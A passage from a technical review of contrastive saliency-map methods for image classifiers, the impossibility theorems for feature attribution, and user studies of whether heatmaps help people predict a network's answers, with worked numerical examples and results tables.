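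Contrastive LRP separated zebras from elephants in the same photograph, which ordinary LRP had not. A second test replaced a small patch around the heatmap's brightest point and measured how far the class's score fell. On VGG-16, the average fall was 0.371 for ordinary LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided backpropagation produced a larger fall, 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class. This again suggests that measuring one class's score is a poor way to test a contrastive map.

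Gu and colleagues concede that their maps for similar classes remain similar. This is expected because the $z^+$ rule makes the signals for different classes converge. In the earlier four-layer example, subtracting the final husky and flute signals and clipping the result leaves (0.020, 0), a small difference that rescaling then displays at full brightness. The zebra and elephant pictures suggest that such a difference can still locate an object, but it is weak evidence of which details of one animal mattered.

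Equal penalties are a further problem when a network has 1,000 classes, because the closest rival counts no more than the most absurd one. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, replaced them with the derivatives of the class's probability:

$$R_a = p_a (1 - p_a), \qquad R_s = -p_a p_s \quad \text{for } s \ne a$$

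In the three-class example, contrastive LRP starts with 6.2 for husky and −3.1 each for wolf and teapot. The softmax version starts with 0.245 for husky, −0.244 for wolf and −0.001 for teapot, so nearly all the negative relevance goes to wolf. These starting values come from the gradient of the probability, but the method uses LRP's rules below the output layer, so the final map is not an attribution of the probability in the sense of the formulas above.

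Iwana and colleagues show maps for "spider web" that leave out almost all of the spider. They also report failures when the object fills the whole picture or is a minor part of it. Failures on objects that fill the picture matter for closely related classes, since a husky, for example, often takes up most of its photograph.

### Competition for pixels

Gupta and Arora, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, compute gradient times input for every class and compare the results at each pixel. If a pixel's value for the chosen class is positive, the pixel stays in the map only if its value for every other class is no higher. If the value is negative, the pixel stays only if its value for every other class is no lower. Pixels that stay keep their value for the chosen class, and all others are set to zero.

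In the husky example, the rule keeps the eyes at 1.0 and removes the snow, which favors "wolf". It also keeps the coat at 5.0, even though the coat contributes equally to "wolf", because the published algorithm keeps ties. If the coat contributed 5.1 to "wolf" instead, the rule would remove the brightest feature in the map. The map doesn't show any margin, because the rival classes affect only which pixels are visible, and the brightness still comes from a single logit.

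Gupta and Arora found that the map became almost blank when they randomized any layer of VGG-19. They explain that with $k$ classes and random weights, each class is equally likely to win a pixel, so the chosen class keeps about one pixel in $k$. The method passes the weight randomization test largely because few pixels remain in the map when the weights are random.

### "Why not other classes?"

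Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compared three ways of combining the maps:

- **Mean contrast** subtracts the plain average of all the rivals' maps.
- **Max contrast** subtracts the map of the strongest rival, so it explains the margin over the runner-up.
- **Weighted contrast** subtracts the rivals' maps with the weights $\alpha_s$ from the softmax formula.

For gradient methods, the weighted contrast is provably equivalent to backpropagating from the softmax probability, which takes only one backward pass. For Grad-CAM, the proof requires leaving out the final ReLU.

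In their first experiment, they changed every pixel slightly in the direction of its attribution's sign, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and nine networks. Weighted contrast raised the target class's probability and the accuracy the most. This result was almost guaranteed, because following the gradient of a probability is the standard way to raise it.

The second experiment is more informative. Wang and Wang used VGG-16 networks trained further on collections of similar things, such as 200 species of birds, and kept only the photographs where the runner-up had a probability above 0.1. They blurred the regions that a map marked as negative, or those it marked as positive, and measured the share of each of the top two classes:

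$$\frac{\exp S_1}{\exp S_1 + \exp S_2}$$

This share depends only on the margin, so the test measures the right quantity. Keeping the positive regions for a class should raise its share, and keeping the negative regions should lower it. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment, this time removing equal numbers of pixels for both kinds of map. These are the results for Grad-CAM on birds:

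| Class and regions kept | Before blurring | Ordinary, 2022 | Weighted, 2022 | Ordinary, 2025 | Weighted, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Top class, negative | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Runner-up, positive | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Runner-up, negative | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

In the last row, keeping only the regions that the ordinary map marks as evidence against the runner-up increases the runner-up's share. The ordinary map is therefore wrong about the direction of the effect on this choice, while the weighted map is right.

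Eriksson and colleagues also found mistakes in the original paper, including a wrong formula and a pixel change of 0.003 reported as 0.001. They could not reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, because theirs had much larger negative areas. They object that judging maps by the class's probability, as was done in the experiments, favors a method that starts from that probability. This objection is decisive for the first experiment but weaker for the second, because the gradient at the original image doesn't determine the effect of a change as large as blurring.

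The advantage shrinks when one class dominates. On photographs where the runner-up had a probability below 0.1, keeping the positive regions gave almost the same result for both maps (0.981 for ordinary and 0.979 for weighted). Eriksson and colleagues suggest that the many improbable classes then have similar weights and their maps cancel, leaving little to subtract. If so, the weighted map for a confident decision is close to an ordinary single-class map.

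### Conflicting reports on softmax gradients

Three years before Wang and Wang, Gupta and Arora also tried gradients of the softmax outputs, and wrote in a footnote that the idea "did not yield good methods". They gave no details, but the two reports may be compatible.

Gupta and Arora judged their maps partly by weight randomization, and their methods multiplied derivatives by pixel values. Changing the score from a logit to a probability doesn't remove the pixel values, so the image would still be visible in the maps after randomization. Wang and Wang report that this change makes almost no visible difference with methods that trace the score back to the pixels, because the image dominates the map. Their clearest improvements came from Grad-CAM and a similar method, which stop at a late layer, and from photographs where the classifier was undecided between two classes. Gupta and Arora may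 have looked at confident decisions, where there is less contrast to see.

A softmax gradient can therefore be the right quantity and still make a poor picture.

### Starting from the foil

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, let the user name the foil. They calculate the training loss as if the foil were the correct label and use its gradient in Grad-CAM. For a classifier, that loss is $-\log p_b$, where $b$ is the foil, and its gradient is:

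$$\nabla(-\log p_b) = \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_b$$

The fact enters this formula only through its probability. The formula therefore addresses "why not $b$?", which matches "why $a$ rather than $b$?" only if $a$ has nearly all the probability. In the husky example with "wolf" as the foil, the coat gets −0.006, the eyes 0.459 and the snow −0.288, which are roughly the margin map's values multiplied by a little over half. With "teapot" as the foil, the snow gets 0.41, about twice its contribution of 0.2 to the margin, because evidence for "wolf" is mixed in.

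Prabhushankar and colleagues show a bird that the network classifies as a spoonbill, and the heatmap for the contrast with "flamingo" highlights its neck. In another example, the contrast between "bull mastiff" and "boxer" highlights the dog's snout. When the foil is the predicted class itself, the heatmap shows what keeps the classifier from being certain, such as the cat in a photograph of a dog and a cat. These examples are plausible, but the team chose them for display and ran no quantitative test, so a highlighted neck may only match what people expect to distinguish the two birds.

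### Removing the shared direction

CASE, from Williamson and colleagues, passed their class-sensitivity test on every network. It works on the feature maps of a late convolutional layer:

1. Use the network's errors on a validation set to find the three classes that it most often confuses with the target class.
2. Compute the gradient of the target logit, $\gamma$, and the average gradient of the three rivals' logits, $\bar\gamma$.
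3. Remove from $\gamma$ the part that points along $\bar\gamma$.
4. Multiply the remainder by the feature maps, add up the results, set negative totals to zero, and enlarge the map.

The third step is a projection:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma - \beta \bar\gamma, \qquad \beta = \frac{\langle \gamma, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\lVert \bar\gamma \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

CASE explains $S_a - \beta \bar S$, where $\bar S$ is the rivals' average logit, and picks a new $\beta$ for each image. If $\beta$ were 1, this would be the margin over the average rival. With "wolf" as the only rival in the husky example, $\beta$ is 0.993, and the values before clipping are 0.04, 0.80 and −0.49, very close to those for the margin.

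In other cases, the projection removes a real difference. Suppose two features have gradients of 4 and 2 for "husky" and 2 and 1 for "wolf". Both features favor "husky", contributing 2 and 1 to the margin. But the husky gradient is twice the wolf gradient, so $\beta$ is 2 and the CASE map is blank. The map is also blank if the wolf gradients are −2 and −1, even though both features then raise "husky" and lower "wolf".

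Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps for blank results and found none in which the remainder was smaller than one ten-thousandth of the original gradient. This rules out only near-perfect cancellation, and a map can be wrong with much less cancellation than that. If the first husky gradient is 4 and the second is 2.2, the contributions to the margin are 2 and 1.2, but CASE gives −0.08 and 0.16. The feature that contributes most to "husky" is shown as counting against it. The remainder in this example is about 4 percent of the original gradient, 400 times the loosest threshold in the check.

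CASE can also change when every logit shifts by the same amount, even though the probabilities stay the same. For example, subtracting the coat's 5.0 from all three logits changes the snow's value from −0.49 to −0.25 but doesn't change the margin map.

For a deletion test, Williamson and colleagues covered the 5 percent of pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell:

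| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |

CASE did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt, and no method differed significantly from it on DenseNet or ResNet. Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM all did significantly better than CASE on VGG. By their figures, this is true of LayerCAM and Score-CAM, but Grad-CAM++ produced a smaller drop than CASE, so the text appears to have that comparison backward.

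The CASE paper explains the VGG result by saying that covering evidence shared by several classes can lower confidence more than covering the evidence that distinguishes them. This explanation is reasonable, and measuring the drop in the margin would be a fairer test. The paper compares CASE only with single-class methods, so we still don't know whether its projection has any advantage over plain subtraction.

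### Vision transformers and contrasts between inputs

CASE requires the feature maps of a convolutional network. A heatmap can be computed from a margin or a probability in any network, but its quality is limited by the method used to propagate the signal backward. Eriksson and colleagues applied contrastive Grad-CAM to a vision transformer fine-tuned on food photographs, and most of the maps seemed unrelated to the image. They suspect that attention mixes information from distant patches, so a position in a late layer no longer corresponds to the same place in the image.

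Gradient-weighted attention rollout gave better maps, though the evidence is only a few pictures. This method weights each layer's attention by its gradients and then multiplies the results across layers. On a plate with both rice and noodles, it highlighted the rice for one class and the noodles for "pad thai". Computing the gradients from the softmax probability sharpened the distinction. For a photograph with one dominant class and several rivals at about 5 percent, the contrastive and ordinary maps looked much the same.

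Some recent methods compare inputs instead of outputs. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) explains transformers that classify text by comparing the model's internal activity on a text with its activity on reference texts from other classes. These references gave better attributions than random ones, and references from the same class gave the worst. *DiffCAM* (2025) compares an image with a reference group, which can be all the images of one class. Both methods address what Miller calls bi-factual questions. It may be useful to know how a husky photograph differs from typical wolf photographs, but that difference did not necessarily affect the margin between the two logits.

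### Choosing the foil

The choice of foil changes the map at least as much as the choice of method. These are the contributions to "husky" in the same photograph, compared with four different foils:

| Foil | Coat | Eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Teapot | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wolf and teapot, equally weighted | 2.5 | 0.9 | −0.15 |
| Wolf and teapot, weighted by probability | 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.50 |

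The snow's score even changes sign, because snow supports "husky" against "teapot" but not against "wolf". Hardly anyone would ask for an equally weighted comparison, and with many classes it subtracts very little. Wang and Wang found that mean contrast over 200 bird species looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM, since each rival has a weight of only 1/199.

**The runner-up** is a sensible default for comparison because the classifier came closest to choosing it. Wang and Wang object that this makes the maps for the top two classes exact opposites and leaves out the third. In one of their pictures, a bird's head counted in favor of the top class, "groove-billed ani", over the runner-up, but it counted even more in favor of the third-place class, "shiny cowbird". Whether this is a fault depends on the question. If someone asks only about the top two species, the cowbird is irrelevant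 and the maps should be opposites.

**A commonly confused class**, as in CASE, suits a developer who studies a classifier's typical errors. But the rival is fixed for each class, so it may have a negligible score in a particular photograph. Williamson and colleagues tried 1, 3, 5 and 10 rivals and found no consistent difference, so the number seems to matter little.

When a person asks why the classifier didn't give a particular answer, the right foil is the answer they expected. The most useful case may be an error, where the foil is the correct label. A softmax-weighted map can fail to answer that question. If a classifier labels a wolf "husky", with "malamute" in second place and "wolf" at a probability of 0.001, the weighted map mostly contrasts "husky" with "malamute". The plain margin between "husky" and "wolf" still works because it gives the foil full weight, however low its probability.

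When the class a user expects is unknown, a program could show labeled margin maps for several foils. A few would probably be enough. When Prabhushankar and colleagues computed all 999 contrasts for a photograph of a bull mastiff, most highlighted the dog's face, since a face is enough to rule out a golf ball or a minibus. The map changed for classes that look like a bull mastiff, such as the boxer.

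## What a correctly computed attribution still leaves undetermined

Even a correct map of the right margin can fit classifiers that reach the same answer in different ways. Suppose the margin of "husky" over "wolf" depends on two features, pale eyes ($x_1$) and a white face ($x_2$), each with the value 1 when present and 0 when removed. Three different classifiers could all give a photograph with both features a margin of 1:

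| Margin | Attribution of eyes | Attribution of face | Margin without the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ (needs both) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ (adds them up) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$ (needs only one) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The attributions come from integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0). For $x_1 x_2$, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is one half. SHAP gives the same values with this baseline. The three maps are identical, but removing the eyes can eliminate the whole margin, half of it or none of it.

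Occlusion can distinguish these classifiers because it gives the eyes scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. But its map for the classifier that needs only one of the two features is blank, even though the features together supply the entire margin. Any map with one number per region must omit some information about the margin. If ten regions can each be present or absent, the margin has 1,024 values, one for each combination, while the map has ten numbers.

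### The direction of a small change

The same problem can arise with a single feature. Let $t$ be the paleness of the eyes, from 0 in the baseline to 1 in the photograph. Suppose one classifier's margin is $t$ and another's is $3t - 2t^2$. Both margins are 0 at the baseline and 1 in the photograph. A complete method must assign the whole difference to the only feature, so the eyes get an attribution of 1 in both cases.

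At $t = 1$, however, the slopes are 1 and −1. If the eyes are slightly paler, at $t = 1.1$, the margins become 1.1 and 0.88. A reader who takes the positive attribution to mean that paler eyes would favor "husky" even more would be right about the first classifier and wrong about the second.

The gradient distinguishes these two classifiers, but it can be the same for classifiers that respond differently when a feature is removed. For example, the margins $t$ and $(1 + t^2)/2$ have the same value and slope at $t = 1$, but removing the eyes reduces the first margin to 0 and the second to 0.5.

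### The impossibility theorems

These examples reflect a general result that Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For any two ways a model might respond to a feature near its current value, there are two models that respond in those different ways but have the same attributions.

In their setting, a user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves by up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the margin rises as the eyes get paler" and "the margin falls", and must decide between them from the attributions alone. The decision rule $h$ can be anything, including a rule that involves a coin toss, and $h(\phi)$ is the probability that the user answers "falls" after seeing the attributions $\phi$. Two numbers describe how well the rule works in the worst case:

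$$\text{specificity} = \min_{f \text{ rises}} \big[ 1 - h(\phi(f)) \big], \qquad \text{sensitivity} = \min_{f \text{ falls}} h(\phi(f))$$

Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models that rise, and sensitivity is the same for all the models that fall. The main theorem is that for every rule:

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A user who ignores the map and answers "falls" with probability 0.9 has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.1, which add up to 1. This is what Bilodeau and colleagues mean by random guessing, and they prove that no way of reading the map can guarantee a higher sum. But their theorem concerns guarantees over a whole class of models, so it doesn't imply that users are wrong half the time about the networks they have.

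The theorem requires three things:

- The attribution method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linearity matters here only for models that add up a separate function of each feature. Each feature must then get the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range that the user asks about.
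- The class of models is rich enough to include models that follow either hypothesis inside that range and consist of straight segments outside it. Networks with ReLUs qualify, because they can reproduce any function made of straight pieces.

Bilodeau and colleagues consider the condition on the baseline mild, since a black image is usually far from the input. The condition fails for a photograph's black pixels when the baseline is also black. This doesn't help the user, because integrated gradients then assigns those pixels zero regardless of how the network uses them.

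The margin between two classes is also an output of the model, so choosing a foil doesn't avoid the theorem.

### How the proof works

The proof exploits the freedom to change a model far from the input. Suppose a feature has the value 1, the user asks about the range from 0.8 to 1.2, and the baseline is 0. One model follows $t$ inside the range and another follows $2 - t$, so both have an output of 1 at the input. A complete method must give a lone feature the attribution $f(1) - f(0)$. Since 0 lies outside the range, we can pick any value for $f(0)$ and connect it by a straight line to the value at 0.8:

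| Behavior near 1 | $f(0.8)$ | Chosen $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Falling | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rising | 0.8 | −4 | 1 | 5 |
| Falling | 1.2 | −4 | 1 | 5 |

The same method works for any other attribution. If the baseline is a collection of inputs, we adjust the average output over that collection instead of a single output. If there are several features, we build a function for each and add the functions together, and linearity ensures that each feature keeps its attribution.

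If a rising model and a falling model have the same attributions, a rule that uses only the attributions must return "falls" with the same probability $q$ for both. It is then correct with probability $q$ for the falling model and $1 - q$ for the rising one. These probabilities sum to 1, so the rule's worst-case probabilities of being correct, taken over all falling models and over all rising models, sum to at most 1.

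A zero attribution therefore doesn't show that a feature is irrelevant, since the output in the top row has a slope of 1 at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio for survival.

Attributions can mislead even for very simple models. Bilodeau and colleagues considered outputs of the form $a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and compared the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ with the sign of the slope. They derive a disagreement rate between 25 and 50 percent for certain baselines, though their proof also needs the baseline to average zero, which they don't state. For example, with $n = 2$ and a baseline split equally between $\sqrt{0.75}$ and $-\sqrt{0.75}$, the signs disagree whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4,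 which happens 31 percent of the time.

### Recourse and spurious features

Ordinary training might produce networks that are easier to read than the theorem's worst case. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight collections of data. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were sets of small images (MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10). They then tried to use attributions for two tasks:

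- **Recourse:** Would increasing or decreasing a feature raise the output more? A rejected loan applicant might ask this about a credit score.
- **Spurious features:** Is the output sensitive to a feature that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray?

To get the correct answers, they ran the network on 20 copies of an example, with one feature changed by up to 10 percent of its range in either direction. In the second task, a feature counted as influential if the output varied more than it did in 80 percent of comparable cases. They repeated this for 20 examples per network and tried 40 cutoffs for turning an attribution into an answer.

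In experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, SHAP and integrated gradients almost always performed close to random guessing. The choice of baseline affected integrated gradients, but the method was often near chance with both baselines they tried. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data can be quite simple, so local slopes are a good guide to larger changes. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

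The image results are weaker evidence about heatmaps than they may seem. Each feature was a single pixel, and the experiment sampled only ten per image, whereas people use heatmaps to judge whole regions such as the eyes. One pixel also has very little effect on most classifications. When Bilodeau and colleagues tried smaller changes, the computed output sometimes stayed the same.

### Asking the model directly

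Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define their question precisely and then run the model on inputs that answer it. To check whether an output responds to a feature, for instance, one can try $n$ random values of the feature and see whether any of them changes the output. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the range has length $\delta$, and the user wants to detect any response that reaches $\varepsilon$. They give the chance of detecting it as:

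$$1 - \Big( 1 - \frac{2 \varepsilon}{L \delta} \Big)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model would be enough for a 92 percent chance. If ten features can all vary together, the fraction in the formula is raised to the tenth power, and a 90 percent chance requires about 22,000 runs.

These figures are too optimistic if the response occurs only at the edge of the range, because half of the values that would reveal it lie outside the range. Five runs then detect it only 67 percent of the time, and ten features could need about 22 million runs. An exhaustive search is therefore practical only for a few features. Testing one particular change takes only one more run. For example, one can edit the eyes to be brown and check whether the classifier still prefers "husky".

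### How the baseline changes the answer

The proof adjusted the model's output at the baseline, but changing only the baseline can alter an attribution just as much. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, describe a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If the baseline uses zero to represent a missing value, a patient whose blood sugar is zero gets no attribution for it, even though that level would be fatal.

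Suppose the model's risk score is the distance of the patient's blood sugar from 90, divided by 10. A patient with a level of 40 has a score of 5, and a complete method divides up the difference between this score and the baseline's:

| Baseline level | Score at baseline | Attribution of blood sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | −4 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 |
| 90 | 0 | 5 |
| 140 | 5 | 0 |

The patient and the model are the same in every row, but the low blood sugar seems protective, irrelevant or dangerous depending on the baseline. Each number is correct as a comparison with its own baseline, but only the comparison with 90, a normal level, answers the question a doctor would probably ask.

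Photographs have no obvious equivalent of a normal level. A black baseline gives no attribution to black pixels, as already described. A blurred copy of the photograph avoids this but favors fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred. Random noise can match some pixels by chance. Averaging over many noise images reduces that problem, but as Sturmfels and colleagues point out, someone still has to choose the noise distribution.

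SHAP involves a similar choice. A program can fill in the missing features without regard to the ones that remain, or in a way that is consistent with them. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions agree only if the features are independent, which neighboring pixels are not.

The baseline also matters for a contrastive map, because the attributions add up to the photograph's margin minus the baseline's. Suppose a black image has a margin of 2 for "husky" over "wolf" and the photograph has a margin of 0.3. The attributions then sum to −1.7, so on balance the map counts against "husky", even though that is the classifier's answer. The map correctly accounts for why the photograph's margin is lower than the black image's, but it doesn't explain why the classifier chose "husky" over "wolf".

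### Same place, different property

Even when a heatmap highlights the right region, it doesn't show which property of that region mattered, such as the color, shape or spacing of a husky's eyes. This limitation motivates *CRAFT* (2022), a method for finding the concepts that a network uses.

A row of four pixels is enough to make the problem exact. Let the two middle pixels be bright, like a pair of eyes, and the outer two black, so that the image is (0, 1, 1, 0). Two classifiers compute the margin differently:

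$$M_{\text{brightness}} = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4}{2}, \qquad M_{\text{spacing}} = x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3 + x_3 x_4$$

The spacing classifier counts the neighboring pairs in which both pixels are bright. For the image (0, 1, 1, 0), both classifiers have a margin of 1, and integrated gradients with a black baseline gives both the map (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Moving one eye a pixel to the right gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which leaves the brightness margin at 1 but reduces the spacing margin to 0. The identical maps don't show that one classifier depends on how bright the eyes are and the other on how close together they are.

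People tend to guess the missing property, and they can be wrong. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) examines ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with stored patches from training images. One stored patch came from a spotted catbird, and a person who saw the network match it with a patch of another photograph might assume that the network matched them for their green color. Altering the images one property at a time showed that texture, contrast and shape made the patches similar and that hue was unimportant, so the network was responding to the dotted pattern.

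*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) points out that saliency maps usually don't highlight general attributes such as color or image quality, because these cannot be localized to individual pixels. If a classifier favored "husky" because the whole photograph had a bluish tint, the attribution might be spread thinly over every pixel, and the map would not show that the tint was the reason.

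### Are real networks better behaved?

One reply to the impossibility theorems is that real networks may be much simpler than the models in the proof. If a model is linear, attributions from a complete and linear method determine its behavior exactly, given the baseline. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, extend this to models that are nearly linear. They assume a method that is complete and linear and that gives zero to any feature that never affects the output. For smooth models, they prove that its attributions have the form:

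$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} + \text{remainder}$$

The size of the remainder depends on how strongly the model curves. For the margin $3t - 2t^2$ at $t = 1$, the slope contributes −1 and the remainder contributes 2, so the curvature makes the total positive. If the curvature were small enough, the total would have the same sign as the slope's contribution.

The bound on the remainder is proportional to the number of features, so it is of little use for a photograph represented by 150,000 numbers unless the curvature is tiny. The proposed extension to ReLU networks smooths out the corners, but as the smoothed network approaches the real one, the curvature at the corners grows without limit, and so does the bound.

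In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, last revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues examine more generally how simple a model has to be for an explanation to be informative. They start with the model's prediction for one input and what a user already knows about the model, expressed as a class of possible functions. They count an explanation as informative if it can narrow down the model's possible predictions on a random sample of other inputs.

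| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradient is limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Some input with a different label | All continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| The closest input with a different label | – | All continuous functions |

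The gradient fails on the larger class of functions because a function can have any slope at one point and then immediately return to its previous course. Limiting the size of the gradient doesn't help unless its rate of change is limited too. The closest input with a different label is informative because every nearer input must have the original label, but in practice search programs find an input that is close but not provably the closest. Collecting more explanations doesn't help either, because the negative results for gradients and SHAP hold for any finite number of them.

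This result also qualifies a claim by Bilodeau and colleagues that the gradient always detects whether a model responds to a small enough change. In their proof, how small the change must be depends on the model. No single size works for every differentiable model, because a model can be flat at the input and rise steeply just beyond it.

The definition of "informative" is strict in requiring the user to rule out possibilities with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether a user could rule them out with high probability, which may be more realistic for networks that nobody designed to mislead. Their results cover tables of data, not images. They accept that a fallible explanation can still help with debugging or exploring data, but conclude that a user needs to know that the model is simple, or stable near the input, before drawing firm inferences. For a particular photograph,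 checking this usually means running the network on altered copies, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. Equally good models can depend on different features, so a ranking that stays the same across all of them can't match each one. This is a problem for someone who wants to learn which features matter in the world, or who expects a retrained classifier to have the same map. It doesn't prevent a map from being faithful to one particular network.

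### Narrower questions

Another reply is that the theorems set too high a standard for a summary. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, compare explanations to statistics such as an average, which reduce complicated things to a few numbers. Two very different sets of incomes can have the same average, but the average is still useful to people who know what it measures. Bordt and colleagues think it is unclear what many attribution methods measure. The methods are all presented as measuring which features are "important", yet they give very different answers, so they can't all be measuring the same thing.

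Bilodeau and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They grant that any summary will be the same for some pairs of models, but they argue that those models can differ in exactly the respect the user wants to test.

A feature cannot, in general, be ignored just because its SHAP values are close to zero throughout the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a function on a ring of data points. The function clearly depends on one feature, but that feature's SHAP values are zero everywhere on the ring. This is possible because SHAP also evaluates the function at combinations of features that never occur in the data, and the function's values there can cancel the feature's effect.

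One remedy is to shuffle each column of the data table separately and compute the SHAP values on the shuffled data. If the average size of a feature's SHAP values is small there, discarding the feature provably has only a small effect on the predictions over that shuffled data. This guarantee is more useful for tables than for photographs, because shuffling every pixel separately produces images that look like noise.

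Measuring how occlusion changes the margin gives similarly narrow information. In the earlier example, covering the eyes changes the answer from "husky" to "wolf", and that result doesn't depend on any assumption about smoothness. For a real network, though, such a result doesn't determine what would happen if the eyes were brown instead of covered, or if the snow were covered as well.

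## Whether heatmaps help people predict and correct a classifier

Despite the impossibility theorems, a heatmap might help people with the classifiers they actually use. Many researchers test this by asking for opinions. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated gradient maps from 1 to 5 on whether each gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the classification. But people can be satisfied with a map that is wrong about the model. In *ConEx* (2026), 58 participants did a more objective task, matching a highlighted concept to one of five candidates. This tests whether people recognize what a map highlights, but not whether they know how the model uses it.

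A stricter test is to ask people to predict the classifier's output for a new image. If the heatmaps help them understand the classifier, they should often be right, and more often than people who never saw the heatmaps.

### Cats and horses

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar photographs with the network's answers, half of which were wrong. Half of the participants also saw an LRP heatmap for each example. Nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were predicting, so heatmaps couldn't reveal the network's answer.

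The people with heatmaps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7 percent of the time, and the others 55.1 percent (p = 0.045), a difference of less than one correct answer over the 14 photographs. Both groups struggled to predict the network's errors. On average, they were right 79.4 percent of the time when the network correctly found the animal, 46.9 percent when it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7 percent when it missed one. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so a person who answered "yes" every time would have scored 71 percent, more than either group.

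The maps did change what people noticed. When participants saw maps, 83.9 percent of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6 percent without maps. People without maps talked more about the background and the color, which may also have mattered to the network.

The choice of method may explain part of the weak result. Alqaraawi and colleagues used LRP with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, and Sixt and colleagues had found that maps made with this setting hardly depend on the class.

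### Huskies, leaves and foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment, which tested six methods on three problems with 1,150 people recruited online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant studied five images with the network's answers, predicted its answers for seven new images without any maps, and then repeated the process twice. One group never saw maps. A control group saw maps of the conspicuous parts of each image, computed without the network, in case any colored picture would make people pay more attention.

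The problems were:

- **Husky or wolf.** The network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of its answers were wrong, so knowing about dogs didn't help.
- **Two families of leaves.** Their shapes don't distinguish them, so people had to find subtler features, such as the veins.
- **Kit fox or red fox.** An ordinary ImageNet network often confuses these two, and half of the answers shown were wrong.

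These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the three rounds:

| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
| Control, computed without the network | 59 | 77 | 56 |
| Gradient | 66 | 85 | 60 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 80 | 57 |
| Integrated gradients | 71 | 83 | 59 |
| SmoothGrad | 74 | 85 | 56 |
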